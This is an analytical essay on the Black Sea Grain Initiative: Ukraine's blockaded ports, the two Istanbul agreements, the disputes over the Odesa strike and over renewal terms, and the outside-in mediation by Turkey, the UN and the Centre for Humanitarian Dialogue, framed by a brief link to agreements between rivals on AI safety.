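# The Black Sea Grain Initiative: a mediated deal between countries at war, and what it suggests for AI safety agreements

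## The blockade of Ukraine's ports in 2022

The Black Sea Grain Initiative, or grain deal, was an arrangement under which Russia let Ukraine export grain by sea while the two countries kept fighting. Turkey and the United Nations (UN) brokered it in Istanbul in July 2022. Over the following year, ships carried nearly 33 million tonnes of grain and other food out of three Ukrainian ports. The deal ended in July 2023, when Russia refused to renew it, and no working agreement has replaced it.

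People concerned with AI safety look at the case to see whether rivals at war could still keep one limited agreement. The states that might one day need an agreement on dangerous AI systems are rivals, and some of them could be at war by then.

The grain deal was a narrow deal, meaning an agreement on one matter between enemies who keep fighting over everything else. A Bloomberg report published by gCaptain, *Turkey and UN Broker New Talks on Russia-Ukraine Black Sea Truce* (2026), describes it as one of the few times in the war that "a narrow truce" held for a while. The word "truce" overstates the deal. *Who are the Winners in the Black Sea Grain Deal?* (2022), a briefing from Crisis Group, a research organisation that follows armed conflicts, reports that a Russian missile hit the port of Odesa the day after the signing. It also reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, confirmed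 that his government had promised nothing that would hinder its military action.

The deal came about through mediation, in which a third party helps two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. The deal eased a blockade, the use of naval force to stop ships from entering or leaving an enemy's ports. Lawyers use the word more strictly and expect a state to declare its blockade publicly, but most writing about the grain deal uses the everyday sense.

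### What Ukraine exported, and how

Before the invasion, Ukraine supplied more than 45 million tonnes of grain a year to the world market, according to the UN Development Group's *Three months into the Black Sea Grain Initiative* (2022). It was the third-largest grain exporter in 2021. The International Transport Forum's policy brief *Dealing with the War's Impacts on Ukraine's Ports* (2022) puts Ukraine's pre-war share of world exports at 18 per cent for maize and 12 per cent each for wheat and barley. Farming accounted for 40 per cent of the country's export earnings and more than a tenth of its GDP, Crisis Group reported.

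About 90 per cent of Ukraine's grain exports left by sea, most of that through four ports: Odesa, Chornomorsk, Pivdennyi (also called Yuzhne) and Mykolaiv. All four lie in the north-western corner of the Black Sea, so a navy that controlled that corner could hold up most of Ukraine's grain exports without occupying any of the ports.

### How the ports closed

Wengle and Dankevych (2022) date the closure of Ukraine's ports to 8 February 2022, when Russia moved six large naval vessels into the Black Sea, ostensibly for exercises, and then used them to block commercial traffic to and from the ports. Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February, and its forces threatened to attack grain ships directly. On 25 February, Russia's navigation authorities declared the north-western Black Sea off limits and warned that they would regard any vessel there as a terrorist threat.

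Russian troops took the ports of Mariupol, Berdyansk, Skadovsk and Kherson in 2022, adding to the five Crimean ports Russia had held since 2014. By July the International Transport Forum counted nine of Ukraine's 18 ports under Russian control, six blocked and three still working. The working ports, Izmail, Reni and Ust-Dunaisk, are small river ports on the Danube.

The big grain ports were in fair shape. Shelling had destroyed the grain terminal at Mykolaiv, but most of the equipment elsewhere still worked, and Ukraine rated the overall damage to its ports as moderate. Ships stayed away because of the mines and the Russian fleet beyond them. Because of the same dangers, marine insurance premiums for business affected by the war had doubled since February. An agreement could take effect quickly partly because nobody had to rebuild a harbour first. The first cargo sailed ten days after the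 signing.

Estimates of the grain stuck in Ukraine ranged from about 20 million tonnes to the 22 million that Crisis Group cited. Exports in May 2022 were 64 per cent lower than in May 2021, and the old crop still filled silos needed for the approaching summer harvest.

Ukraine tried other routes. Ship calls at Izmail almost quadrupled between January and May, until around 100 vessels were waiting at the entrance to the canal that serves the Danube ports. Rail was no easier, because Ukrainian tracks are wider than those in most of the European Union, and workers had to move every cargo to other wagons or change the wheels at the border. Crisis Group estimated that overland exports could reach at most 1 million tonnes a month, a fifth of what the Black Sea route could carry. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken about twenty months, without moving any of the new harvest. Hauling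 grain to more distant foreign ports also added about 150 dollars a tonne, roughly three times the average cost of shipping a tonne between continents.

A rail corridor through Belarus to Baltic ports such as Klaipeda in Lithuania would have avoided the change of tracks, because Belarus uses the same gauge as Ukraine and the Baltic states. Belarus was reportedly willing to discuss the idea if it could also export its own goods through the Baltic ports. In a brief published on 11 July 2022, eleven days before the Black Sea Grain Initiative was signed, the International Transport Forum warned that allowing this would undercut the sanctions on Belarus and that Russia could use the same route. It concluded that an international agreement on safe sea corridors would be better.

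### Who needed the grain

Some importers relied heavily on Ukraine. In 2021 it supplied nearly half of Tunisia's imported wheat, more than a third of Thailand's, and at least a quarter of Bangladesh's and Israel's. Others bought more grain elsewhere. Brazil loaded 306,000 tonnes of grain for Egypt in April 2022, more than double the amount a year earlier, and American shipments to Egypt rose by 88 per cent. The grain trade adjusted, but buyers in Africa and the Middle East were competing for a smaller supply at higher prices, which poor countries could least afford.

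The number of people who went hungry as a result is harder to estimate. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization projected that scarce supply and high prices could add 8 to 13 million people to the world's undernourished in 2023. I would not rely on UNDG's much larger figure of 47 million people pushed into acute hunger, which it attributed to the blockade's effect on prices.

The figure comes from a text that argued for the deal and acknowledged that the food crisis existed before the blockade worsened it.

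President Vladimir Putin claimed that Ukrainian grain made up only 0.5 per cent of the world's food, and his government blamed Western sanctions for high prices. Even if that figure were right, it would understate Ukraine's importance to importing countries, because most food is eaten in the country that grows it. Countries that have to import wheat depend on the much smaller amount sold across borders, and Ukraine had supplied about an eighth of that.

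### Why Ukraine would not clear the mines

Accounts differ on whose mines they were. Wengle and Dankevych list mines among the ways Russian forces threatened grain ships. But Crisis Group describes mines near the Ukrainian coast as a deterrent to Russian landings, so at least some of them served Ukraine's defence. Other mines had drifted loose, and sailors reported them as far away as the south-western Black Sea.

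Turkey offered military help to clear the mines off Odesa. Ukraine declined because clearing them would have left the city open to attack from the sea. A lane that is safe for grain carriers is also safe for landing ships, and Ukraine had no way to make Russia keep its landing ships out. On 8 July Lavrov said that Russia would let the grain out if Ukraine removed the mines. For Ukraine's generals, this meant giving up a main defence of the country's largest port on the word of the state that was attacking it.

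The quarrel slowed the talks and nearly ended them. The negotiators eventually avoided the dispute by agreeing to leave the mines in place and have Ukrainian pilots guide the cargo ships past them.

### Turkey, the straits and the mediators

Another idea, raised by several countries including the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, was to have warships escort the grain. But warships from outside the Black Sea can enter it only through two Turkish straits, the Dardanelles and the Bosporus, and the 1936 Montreux Convention gives Turkey control over warships that pass through them.

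When Turkey is neutral in a war, the treaty lets it close the straits to the warships of the countries fighting. DW's *Could Turkey close its waterway to the Russian navy?* quotes the one exception, in Article 19, which allows warships cut off from their bases to return to them. Lieber Institute's *Closing the Turkish Straits in Times of War* explains that Article 20 gives Turkey full discretion over the passage of foreign warships if it is at war itself, and Article 21 gives it the same discretion if it believes war is imminent.

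Turkey restricted the passage of warships through its straits on 28 February 2022, four days into the invasion. The Lieber Institute describes the restriction as applying to Russian and Ukrainian warships, while USNI News (2022) reported that it covered warships of every country. Both mention an exception for ships returning to base. The restriction made it hard for Russia to bring in reinforcements from its other fleets, but the ships it already had in the Black Sea were enough to keep the ports shut. It also hindered Western navies from escorting merchant ships. Ukraine could therefore reopen the route only by driving the Russian ships back, which it could not yet do, or by getting Russia's consent.

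Turkey was well placed to seek that consent. It belonged to NATO and had supplied Ukraine with weapons, but it had not joined the sanctions on Russia and still let Russian aircraft cross its airspace. The UN, under Secretary-General António Guterres, worked with Turkey on the plan and could speak for the importing countries. However, Russia had blocked the Security Council from endorsing a wider peacemaking role for Guterres. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation group based in Geneva, advised the UN during the talks.

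### Timeline

- **22 July 2022:** Russia and Ukraine sign separate, parallel agreements with Turkey and the UN in Istanbul, valid for 120 days.
- **1 August 2022:** The first ship, the *Razoni*, leaves Odesa with about 26,000 tonnes of maize for Tripoli in Lebanon.
- **29 October to 2 November 2022:** Russia suspends its participation after a drone attack on its ships at Sevastopol, then returns following Turkish and UN mediation.
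- **18 November 2022:** The parties renew the deal for another 120 days.
- **17 March 2023:** They renew it a second time, but Russia agrees to only 60 days, as Global Issues' *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* (2023) records.
- **17 May 2023:** Guterres announces a third renewal, again for 60 days, in a statement that UNCTAD (2023), the UN's trade and development body, published.
- **17 July 2023:** Russia refuses a further renewal and the deal expires. The last operational update from the United Nations (2023) gives a total of 32,817,650 tonnes shipped.
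- **December 2026:** No deal is in force. A Russian diplomat saw no prospect of reviving it in October, according to The Moscow Times' *No Prospect of Reviving Black Sea Grain Deal, Russian Diplomat Says* (2026), although Russia and Turkey were still discussing grain shipments in late November, as the Russian news site Life.ru reported in *Турция хочет вернуть зерновые поставки через Чёрное море* (2026).

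## What the two Istanbul agreements promised

Two short documents came out of the ceremony in Istanbul on 22 July 2022. The grain deal, formally the United Nations' *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, covers in two pages how ships would get in and out of Ukraine. The Russia-UN memorandum deals mostly with Russia's own exports of food and fertilizer. Neither mentions the other, although Guterres had offered them as a package.

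### The grain deal, clause by clause

The opening paragraphs name Turkey, Russia and Ukraine as the parties and give the purpose as safe navigation for exports of grain, related foodstuffs and fertilizers, "including ammonia", from Odesa, Chornomorsk and Yuzhny. They leave out Mykolaiv, Ukraine's other big grain port.

Most of the nine clauses, A to I, cover how ships are handled. Clause A creates the Joint Coordination Centre (JCC), an office in Istanbul with Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN staff. Ships register with the JCC and follow an agreed route, the humanitarian corridor, while the parties track them remotely. Warships, military aircraft and drones must keep a distance that the JCC sets. Joint teams inspect every ship for unauthorised cargo and people at a Turkish harbour near the straits.

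Clause C, which deals with the fighting, puts all activity in Ukrainian territorial waters under Ukraine's "authority and responsibility". In Ukrinform's *Ukraine does not sign any documents with Russia in Istanbul*, Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser in the Ukrainian president's office, said his government took this to mean that no Russian ships would escort the grain, no Russian representatives would be in the ports, and any provocation would meet an immediate military response. The clause also settled the dispute over mines in Ukraine's favour. If the approaches needed clearing, the work would be done by another country's minesweeper that all the parties had accepted. Ukraine could therefore veto any clearing of the mines that protected Odesa.

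The same clause bans attacks on merchant ships, other civilian vessels and "port facilities engaged in this Initiative". The text does not define "engaged", so the phrase could cover the whole of a named port, or only the quays and silos that were handling grain at the time.

Under Clause H, the deal ran for 120 days and could be "extended automatically for the same period" unless a party gave notice that it intended to terminate or modify it. OSW's *Grain under fire* (2022), an analysis from a Polish government-funded research centre, described renewal as possible only if all parties agreed. That is slightly stricter than the clause, because silence was enough to renew the deal. But any one party could still end it by giving notice, with no reason or minimum notice period required.

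Clause I protects the UN from liability. No clause covers settling disputes, imposing penalties or suspending the deal partway through a term.

### One text, two signings

Ukrainian officials did not want their names on the same document as Russia's, as The Moscow Times' *Ukraine, Russia Sign Grain Export Deal With UN, Turkey* (2022) reported from the ceremony. The mediators therefore prepared two identical agreements for the countries to sign separately. Oleksandr Kubrakov, Ukraine's infrastructure minister, signed one, and Sergei Shoigu, Russia's defence minister, signed the other. Hulusi Akar, Turkey's defence minister, and Guterres signed both.

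Podolyak wrote that under this arrangement Ukraine was taking on obligations to Turkey and the UN, and Russia was doing the same in its own copy. On this legal view, the two enemies promised each other nothing. The text does not fit this view well. The separate signings spared Ukraine a political embarrassment, but each copy still lists Russia and Ukraine together as parties, and "the Parties" agree not to attack.

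The documents show that the UN was a witness, though accounts of its role differ too. Their first paragraph names three parties, all states. Ukraine's signed copy, reproduced in the peace agreement database PA-X as *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports* (2022), lists Kubrakov and Akar under "Signed" and Guterres under "Witnessed". Guterres's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, told reporters "We are a witness to this agreement" in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* of 14 March 2023. Guterres's annual report, the United Nations' *Determined* (2023), uses the same word. OSW, however, described each copy as an agreement between Turkey, the UN and either Russia or Ukraine, much as Podolyak did. Kubrakov later called the UN and Turkey "guarantors" in a tweet that appears in Novaya Gazeta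 Europe's *Kyiv* (2023).

The UN had no vote on renewal and no power to change the terms. Turkey was a full party, but the word "guarantor" does not appear in the text. Ukraine had refused to rely on Russia's word and looked to Turkey and the UN instead, but neither had promised to act against a side that broke the deal.

### The memorandum, and what the UN could deliver

Guterres signed the second document as one of its two sides, and Russia's first deputy prime minister, Andrei Belousov, signed for the other. Under paragraph 4 of the United Nations' *Memorandum of Understanding*, the document "is not an international treaty" and creates no rights or obligations under international law.

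| | Grain deal | Russia-UN memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | Russia, Ukraine, Turkey | Russia, UN Secretariat |
| Legal force | Not stated | None, under paragraph 4 |
| Term | 120 days, renewable | Three years |
| Way out | Notice, with no minimum period | Three months' written notice |
| Disputes | No provision | Consultations |

The UN's main undertaking was to "endeavor to engage relevant authorities and the private sector" so that Russian food and fertilizer would be exempt in practice from the sanctions on Russia. Officially, the sanctions did not cover these goods. Russia's complaint was about the services needed to trade them, such as payments, insurance and shipping, and the memorandum mentions obstacles in "finance, insurance and logistics". The UN also agreed to exchange information with Russia through UNCTAD and to advise Russian companies on selling to the UN.

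In the same document, Russia promised to help food, sunflower oil and fertilizer leave the Black Sea ports that Ukraine held, not only the three ports in the grain deal. This commitment was meant to last three years, far longer than the grain deal's 120 days, but it gave Ukraine very little. When Russia ended the grain deal in July 2023, Guterres said in the United Nations' *The Secretary-General press remarks on the Black Sea Initiative* (2023) that Russia had ended this commitment as well, and added that "participation in these agreements is a choice".

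The memorandum was a side payment, a benefit to one party on a separate matter in return for its consent. Its weakness was that the UN, unlike Russia, did not control what it offered. Russia gave safe passage, and could order its fleet to leave the grain ships alone and reverse the order at any time. The UN offered easier trade, which depended on Western governments, banks, insurers and shipping companies, none of which had signed. Dujarric told reporters in the March briefing that the UN was working to turn all the lights green, "but we're not the ones who have hands on the switch". The results that Guterres listed in July 2023 had also depended on others: American and British licences, an exemption in an EU sanctions package, and a payment channel through the bank JP Morgan.

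The UN was honest to promise only that it would "endeavor". It could not order the EU to lift restrictions on a Russian bank, so it had no power to keep a firmer promise, and Russia knew this when it signed. But the wording meant that the UN could do everything it had promised and Russia could still not get the result it wanted. Ukraine bore the risk, since it could lose the use of its ports if Russia was disappointed, even though Ukraine had not signed that agreement and did not control the measures it covered.

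Russia's demands also became more specific than the text. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on Istanbul agreements* (2023), from 20 March, tied any further renewal to five points:

- reconnecting the Russian Agricultural Bank to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments
- supplies of farm machinery, parts and maintenance
- insurance and access to foreign ports
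- the ammonia pipeline from Togliatti in Russia to Odesa
- the frozen assets of Russian food and fertilizer companies

In July, the Russian Foreign Ministry complained in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Istanbul agreements* (2023) that none of the "five systematic objectives stipulated" in the memorandum had come about. The memorandum doesn't list these objectives. It covers some of them in general terms, but names neither SWIFT nor the bank. Both Istanbul texts mention ammonia, but neither mentions a pipeline. The ministry had partly conceded this two months earlier in its *Press release on the situation around the Istanbul Agreements* (2023), which said that the transit of ammonia was "not stipulated directly" but followed from the logic of the deal.

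Clause H let Russia end the grain deal for any reason, so in practice it could make renewal depend on the memorandum, whether or not the texts connected the two.

### The missile strike on Odesa

On 23 July 2022, the day after the agreements were signed, two Russian Kalibr cruise missiles hit the port of Odesa and air defences shot down two more, according to the Ukrainian military's account in CBS News' *Russia hits Ukraine's Black Sea port in wake of grain deal*. Ukraine's foreign ministry accused Russia of "undermining its commitments before the U.N. and Turkey", which matches Podolyak's view that Russia had made its promises to the UN and Turkey.

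Russia first told Turkey that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this attack", according to remarks by Akar that Daily Sabah (2022) reported that day. On 24 July the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Kalibr missiles had destroyed military infrastructure in the port, including a patrol boat (Kyiv Post, *Russia admits missile strike on Odesa port*). Neither she nor the Russian army offered evidence, and the news agency AFP could not confirm the claim (The New Arab, *Russia claims strike on Odessa port 'hit Ukrainian military targets'*). Yevgeny Popov, a Russian member of parliament and television host, argued that Russia had kept to the agreement because it had "simply destroyed the military infrastructure of Ukraine" (Ukrinform, *Russia’s representatives acknowledge strike on Odesa port, contradicting each other*).

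Some outside observers agreed that there was no breach. *An International Negotiation Process Leads to a Fragile Agreement in Ukraine*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, drew on the Russia analyst Alexandra Prokopenko to conclude that the attack "didn't technically violate the agreement".

That depends on what the missiles hit, and the reports conflict. Ukraine Business News' *Russia fired missiles at the port of Odesa* said that a pumping station caught fire and grain storage was not damaged. But Mezha's *Russia changes its tune on Odesa rocket strike* cited reports that the strike had destroyed a railcar unloading point and a warehouse used for loading grain. The only vessels clause C protects are civilian ones, so it does not cover a patrol boat, but a grain warehouse in one of the three named ports is much harder to exclude. The clause has no exception for facilities that also serve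 the military, so Popov's argument would not cover a building that handled both grain and weapons.

Russia's one better argument was that no facility was yet "engaged" in anything, since the first ship did not sail until 1 August. But clause H starts the agreement's term on the date of signature. The strike probably broke the deal if the warehouse report is right, but probably did not if the missiles hit only a boat and a pumping station. Even then, it plainly conflicted with the "maximum assurances" of safety in clause A. Russia's initial denial is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the strike was permissible all along.

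The deal provided for inspecting ships, but it had no procedure for investigating an attack on a port and gave nobody that job. Akar said that Turkey was concerned and would keep fulfilling its obligations, according to Ukrinform's *Türkiye negotiate with Ukraine, Russia after strike on Odesa*. Ukraine protested but also went ahead with the deal.

### Sixty days or 120

The second test concerned the renewal clause. On 13 March 2023, five days before the second term ran out, Russia said after talks in Geneva that it would accept an extension of only 60 days. Kubrakov replied that this contradicted the document, which called for at least 120.

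The UN's position became firmer during the week. On 13 March it only "noted" the Russian announcement, according to UN News' *UN stresses ‘full commitment’ to Ukraine grain deal* (2023). The next day Dujarric said that the agreement "foresees a renewal of 120 days" but that the priority was to keep it going. When a reporter asked whether a 60-day offer conformed to the text, he answered, "I'm not going to pretend to be a lawyer today." By 16 March he had told Reuters that the text "is clear and it calls for a 120-day rollover", in a report carried by Country Guide as *UN backs Turkey, Ukraine in call for 120-day grain deal rollover* (2023). Zakharova suggested that the UN's incompetence might explain the difference in interpretation.

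On 18 March Ukraine, Russia, the UN and Turkey all announced an extension, but Ukraine and Russia gave different lengths. Kubrakov tweeted that it was for 120 days, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Black Sea Grain Initiative prolonged by 120 days* (2023). Russia told the other participants in a letter, which Zakharova posted, that it was for 60 days, to 18 May, and that any further extension depended on "tangible progress" for Russian exports, as NTD's *Russia extends grain deal for 60 days* reported. The UN and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, confirmed the extension without giving its length, according to DW's *Black Sea grain deal extended, UN says* (2023).

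Ukraine had the stronger argument on the wording. "For the same period" can only mean 120 days, and clause H offers no shorter renewal. Russia's case rested on the end of the clause, which allows a party to give notice that it wants to "modify" the deal but does not explain what happens next. Such a notice may stop the automatic renewal, so that the deal lapses unless the parties agree on new terms. In that case Russia could offer 60 days, and the others would have to accept or lose the deal. The Foreign Ministry gave a similar account on 20 March, saying that Moscow had "decided to shorten" the period and had told the others, and that "no formal objections followed". Kubrakov had objected publicly in a tweet, which may not count as a formal objection.

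The length of the term determined whether Russia had the right under the deal to leave on 18 May. It had no such right if the term was 120 days, because the text has no early exit, but a 60-day term would let it leave two months sooner and use the deadline to press its demands. The two sides never had to settle the question, because on 17 May Russia agreed to continue for two more months. Kubrakov declared that the deal would "continue to be valid till 18July as signed before", as S&P Global quoted him, while Russia's Foreign Ministry described the new end date of 17 July as the end of "the planned 120-day cycle". Ships had kept sailing for two months while the two sides disagreed about the length of the term, and the UN's refusal to specify the number of days probably helped.

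### The deal's status in law

The grain deal does not state whether it is legally binding. *The Law of Treaties in Wartime*, published by Just Security during the deal's first term, concluded that it is. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so the name "Initiative" does not prevent the deal from being one. The International Court of Justice once found that even the minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain bound both countries. The deal also uses the usual language of obligation, with "Parties" who "agree" and things that "shall" happen. The memorandum's express disclaimer strengthens the case, since it shows that the drafters knew how to avoid a binding commitment.

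When Russia suspended its participation in October 2022, it had no suspension clause to rely on. General treaty law allows suspension in some circumstances, such as another party's serious breach or the impossibility of performance. The text was binding, but no court or arbitrator had the authority to decide whether Ukraine had misused the corridor, so the dispute went to Erdogan and Guterres. Just Security's contributors think that treaty law "likely played a significant background role" in Russia's return. Their evidence is thin, consisting mainly of a Turkish official's remark that Russia had not notified Turkey of the suspension. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether legal constraints influenced the mediators.

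Russia's final exit in July 2023 raised less difficulty. It cited clause H and notified Turkey, Ukraine and the UN on the last day of the term, which the text allowed. After the exit, only the general law of war covered the ships and ports.

Under that law, a country at war may stop merchant ships outside neutral waters and search them for arms, a practice called visit and search. The grain deal had given Russia something similar by consent in Turkish harbours, where its navy had no right to search ships. Russia went back to searching at sea after the deal ended. On 13 August 2023 one of its patrol ships fired warning shots at the cargo ship *Sukru Okan*, boarded it, found no contraband and let it go. Ukraine called this a gross violation of international law. Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College, in the Lieber Institute's *Russia-Ukraine War at Sea* (2023), judged it a "by the book"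 search.

Pedrozo, however, did not consider Russia's closure of the ports a lawful blockade. A blockade must be publicly declared, backed by enough force to be effective, and applied equally to ships from every country. In his view, Russia's navigation warnings did not amount to a declaration, and by mid-2023 its fleet could no longer enforce a blockade. Dannenbaum (2023), in *International Humanitarian Law and Russia’s Termination of the Black Sea Grain Initiative*, was more tentative but also doubted that Russia had met the requirements. On the usual view, a lawful blockade would allow Russia to capture neutral ships for trying to get through. Without one, Russia could not seize them merely for carrying Ukrainian grain, and its warning of 19 July 2023 that it would treat all ships bound for Ukraine as potential carriers of military cargo did not make those ships lawful targets.

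The two lawyers disagree about the ports and the grain. The United States holds that an enemy's "war-sustaining" exports can be military targets because they pay for the war. Pedrozo points out that this argument could apply to Ukraine's grain, even though the US government condemned Russia's attacks on it. Dannenbaum replies that most states reject this doctrine and that it would not justify attacks on food anyway. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, gives food and food stores special protection, and general support for an economy is not "direct support" for military action. Dannenbaum has the stronger argument on grain silos because the rule he cites was written specifically for food.

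Cranes, quays and fuel depots have less protection. Under the general law, a port facility with a military use can be a lawful target, subject to limits on harm to civilians, so each attack needs its own assessment. Clause C was stricter and banned all attacks on facilities engaged in the grain trade, but that ban expired with the deal. Russian missiles and drones struck Odesa on 18 and 19 July 2023 and destroyed 60,000 tons of grain (Pedrozo, *Can the Black Sea Grain Initiative Continue Without Russian Participation?*, Lieber Institute, 2023).

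## The mediators' case: a limited agreement can work in the middle of a war

The mediators of the grain deal think that two governments can keep a practical agreement while they are at war, and that outsiders can help them reach it. In the United Nations' *Remarks on Signing of Black Sea Grain Initiative* (2022), Guterres called the deal "an agreement for the world" and said it was unprecedented between two parties in a bloody conflict. He acknowledged in the same speech that people were dying every day. Erdogan, quoted by Crisis Group, claimed "justified pride in paving the way" for the deal and hoped it would revive the prospects for peace.

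David Harland, executive director of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), makes the case most boldly. He argues that the deal worked even though it appeared to break the two main rules of mediation theory. By his figures, it earned Ukraine about 10 billion euros during the invasion. If he is right, diplomats need not wait for a war to wind down before trying to settle one part of it.

### From Nairobi to Istanbul

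On 22 March 2022, less than four weeks into the war, a Kenyan diplomat told Richard Wilcox at a conference in Nairobi that the blockade was driving up food prices in the city. Wilcox was an adviser to HD and had worked for the UN's World Food Programme. *Inside the UN's high-stakes deal to open Ukraine's grain corridor* (Lynch, 2022) reconstructs what followed from interviews and internal documents.

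Before he left Nairobi, Wilcox wrote a confidential concept note in his hotel room proposing a protected shipping lane through Ukraine's defensive mines. Ukraine would earn export revenue, and Russia would protect its standing with important countries in Africa and the Middle East. In exchange for suspending the blockade, Russia would also get assurances that Western powers would not hinder its wheat and fertilizer exports. The note already contained both halves of the July package. Wilcox thought that mediation could align the two sides' interests "irrespective of the course of the war".

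His colleague Maryna Domushkina was separately exploring the same idea in Kyiv. She contacted Olena Kovalova, a former deputy agriculture minister whose task was to work out how Ukraine could ship grain in wartime. HD also took the plan to Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, head of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and through the WTO to the leaders of the African Union. Harland passed the note to Guterres in late March. Britain expressed interest in raising the idea with the G7 group of rich countries. The United States was sceptical at first but supportive.

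The UN gives itself more of the credit. Dujarric told Lynch that UN staff had been discussing plans since early March and had drawn on many sources inside and outside the organisation. The UN's shipping agency had its own proposal for a corridor. The United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in Türkiye, 21–22 July* (2022) credits Guterres with first proposing the initiative to Russia and Ukraine in April. Lynch obtained the concept note, so its contents are not in doubt, but its influence on the UN's plan is harder to establish because most of the people who could judge it had a stake in who got the credit.

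Harland, Wilcox and Domushkina took the train to Kyiv in April. Officials there doubted that a deal was practical. Harland lists their worries in *Russia-Ukraine grain deals*: Russian troops were still advancing, the army needed the workers, Russian forces stood on the outskirts of Mykolaiv, and ships would have to find a way through the mines. HD brought in technical experts to show that exports could still work. The government also found a message that suited it, that Ukraine would keep feeding the world despite the invasion.

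Guterres met Putin in Moscow on 26 April. Public attention went mostly to his request for help evacuating people from the besieged Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, which Putin granted. Guterres also raised the grain proposal, but the UN left it out of its official summary of the meeting. Neither Putin nor Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rejected the proposal, although Zelensky was annoyed that Guterres had visited Moscow first.

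On 10 May Guterres set up two task forces. Martin Griffiths, the UN's emergency relief coordinator and HD's founding director, led the one on Ukrainian shipments. Rebeca Grynspan, the head of UNCTAD, led the one on Russian food and fertilizer. HD lent a negotiator to each team, David Gorman to Griffiths's and Wilcox to Grynspan's. Having two task forces let the UN bargain with Russia over Russian exports without including Ukraine in those talks.

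Turkey was pursuing a plan of its own. Isachenko (2023), in *Turkey in the Black Sea Region*, cites media reports that Turkish and Russian officials had worked out a scheme without Ukraine. Turkey would help to clear the mines around Odesa and escort the grain ships, the ships would be checked as Russia demanded, and a centre in Istanbul would coordinate the traffic. Ukraine again objected to losing its mines. Isachenko quotes a Ukrainian expert who listed what Kyiv would need first, including enough anti-ship missiles, warships from NATO countries it trusted, the withdrawal of Russian ships to their bases and an end to hostilities.

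The July agreement contained none of those guarantees. It kept the Istanbul centre and the inspections from the Turkish-Russian scheme but dropped the mine clearance and the naval escort.

The last obstacles fell within about ten days. On 13 July military delegations from Russia, Ukraine and Turkey met UN officials in Istanbul to discuss how the ships would travel and who would check them. The next day the US Treasury issued a broad licence for food-related transactions. On 19 July the EU let its members unfreeze some assets of sanctioned Russian banks for the food trade, and Erdogan met Putin in Tehran. Crisis Group wrote that the Tehran meeting "appears to have been critical", but did not report what the two men said.

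Guterres interrupted his annual leave to fly to Istanbul. On 22 July he signed the memorandum with the Russian delegation before going to the ceremony for the grain deal, so Russia had its side payment in writing before it committed to the corridor. The two ministers signed the grain deal facing each other from opposite ends of a table (UNCTAD, 2022).

### Mediation from the outside in

Harland contrasts this history with what mediators call facilitation. A facilitator brings the two sides into contact, builds some trust, and helps them move from their opening demands towards a compromise, but the parties supply the substance. In outside-in mediation, the mediators first work out a deal that could serve both sides, then gather support from the countries the conflict is hurting, and only then approach the belligerents.

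Harland describes the grain deal as "constructed by third parties on behalf of third parties". He doubts that Russia and Ukraine would have agreed to it if somebody had simply invited them to a meeting about grain. Each side still had to find the deal worthwhile on its merits. But with third parties involved, refusing would also disappoint countries whose support both governments wanted.

Events did not follow the theory's order exactly. Lynch says that after Wilcox wrote the note, HD canvassed Ukrainian and Russian officials in the same period as African and Middle Eastern figures. Domushkina's contact with Kovalova also gave HD an early view from inside the Ukrainian grain sector. The mediators did arrive with a nearly complete proposal, which is the more important part of Harland's claim, but they had designed it in contact with the people who would have to carry it out.

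Decent evidence suggests that the coalition mattered to Moscow. Macky Sall, Senegal's president and chair of the African Union, visited Russia to press the case. The Program on Negotiation cites Prokopenko's observation that Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Turkey had warned Russia that grain shortages could destabilise the region. Lavrov was due to leave on an African tour the day after the signing, and on 21 July Putin ordered preparations for a second Russia-Africa summit. Harland thinks a statement by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was "perhaps" decisive, but does not explain how he knows.

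The summit is also the best evidence against relying on such a coalition. When Russia ended the deal on 17 July 2023, African leaders were about to meet Putin in St Petersburg. Harland expected both them and Turkey to press Putin to rejoin, but Russia stayed out. The importing countries could make a refusal embarrassing, which seems to have helped in 2022, but a year later Putin was willing to accept the embarrassment.

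Harland sees a similar structure in climate talks, arms control and negotiations over cyber warfare, where much of the harm from failure falls on countries outside the talks. But asked whether outside-in mediation could revive the grain deal or serve as a model elsewhere, he answers that "we cannot be sure".

### What Turkey brought

Turkey had ships, ports and trade to offer, which the UN did not, and it controlled the straits. Grain from Odesa reaches the Mediterranean through the Bosporus, so Turkish waters were the natural place to inspect it. Both Russia and Turkey's Western allies had welcomed Turkey's closure of the straits to warships, according to *Türkiye's Diplomatic Balancing Act* (Özdemir, 2024), a paper from the research centre of Turkey's state broadcaster.

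Turkey could also talk to both presidents. It had sold Ukraine its Bayraktar combat drones, agreed to build two corvettes for the Ukrainian navy and voted for Ukraine's territorial integrity at the UN. It had pipelines, tourism and growing trade with Russia. By 2022 Turkey was Russia's second-largest trading partner, and sanctions had made Moscow more dependent on the Turkish market. Erdogan had hosted the two foreign ministers in Antalya on 10 March and peace negotiators in Istanbul on 29 March. Those talks did not bring peace, but Turkish officials came away familiar with each side's positions.

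Turkey had its own reasons to want the grain moving. It was the world's second-largest exporter of pasta, and it bought 70 per cent of its imported wheat from Russia and 17 per cent from Ukraine. Isachenko cites media reports that Ukraine gave Turkey a 25 per cent discount on grain in connection with the deal. Food also mattered to Erdogan at home, where he faced elections in 2023 with official inflation near 80 per cent. Özdemir acknowledges that the deal protected Turkey's food supplies but denies that this was the main motive. His paper is partisan and not always reliable. He credits Erdogan with persuading Putin to resume shipments after Russia withdrew in July 2023, but Putin did not do so.

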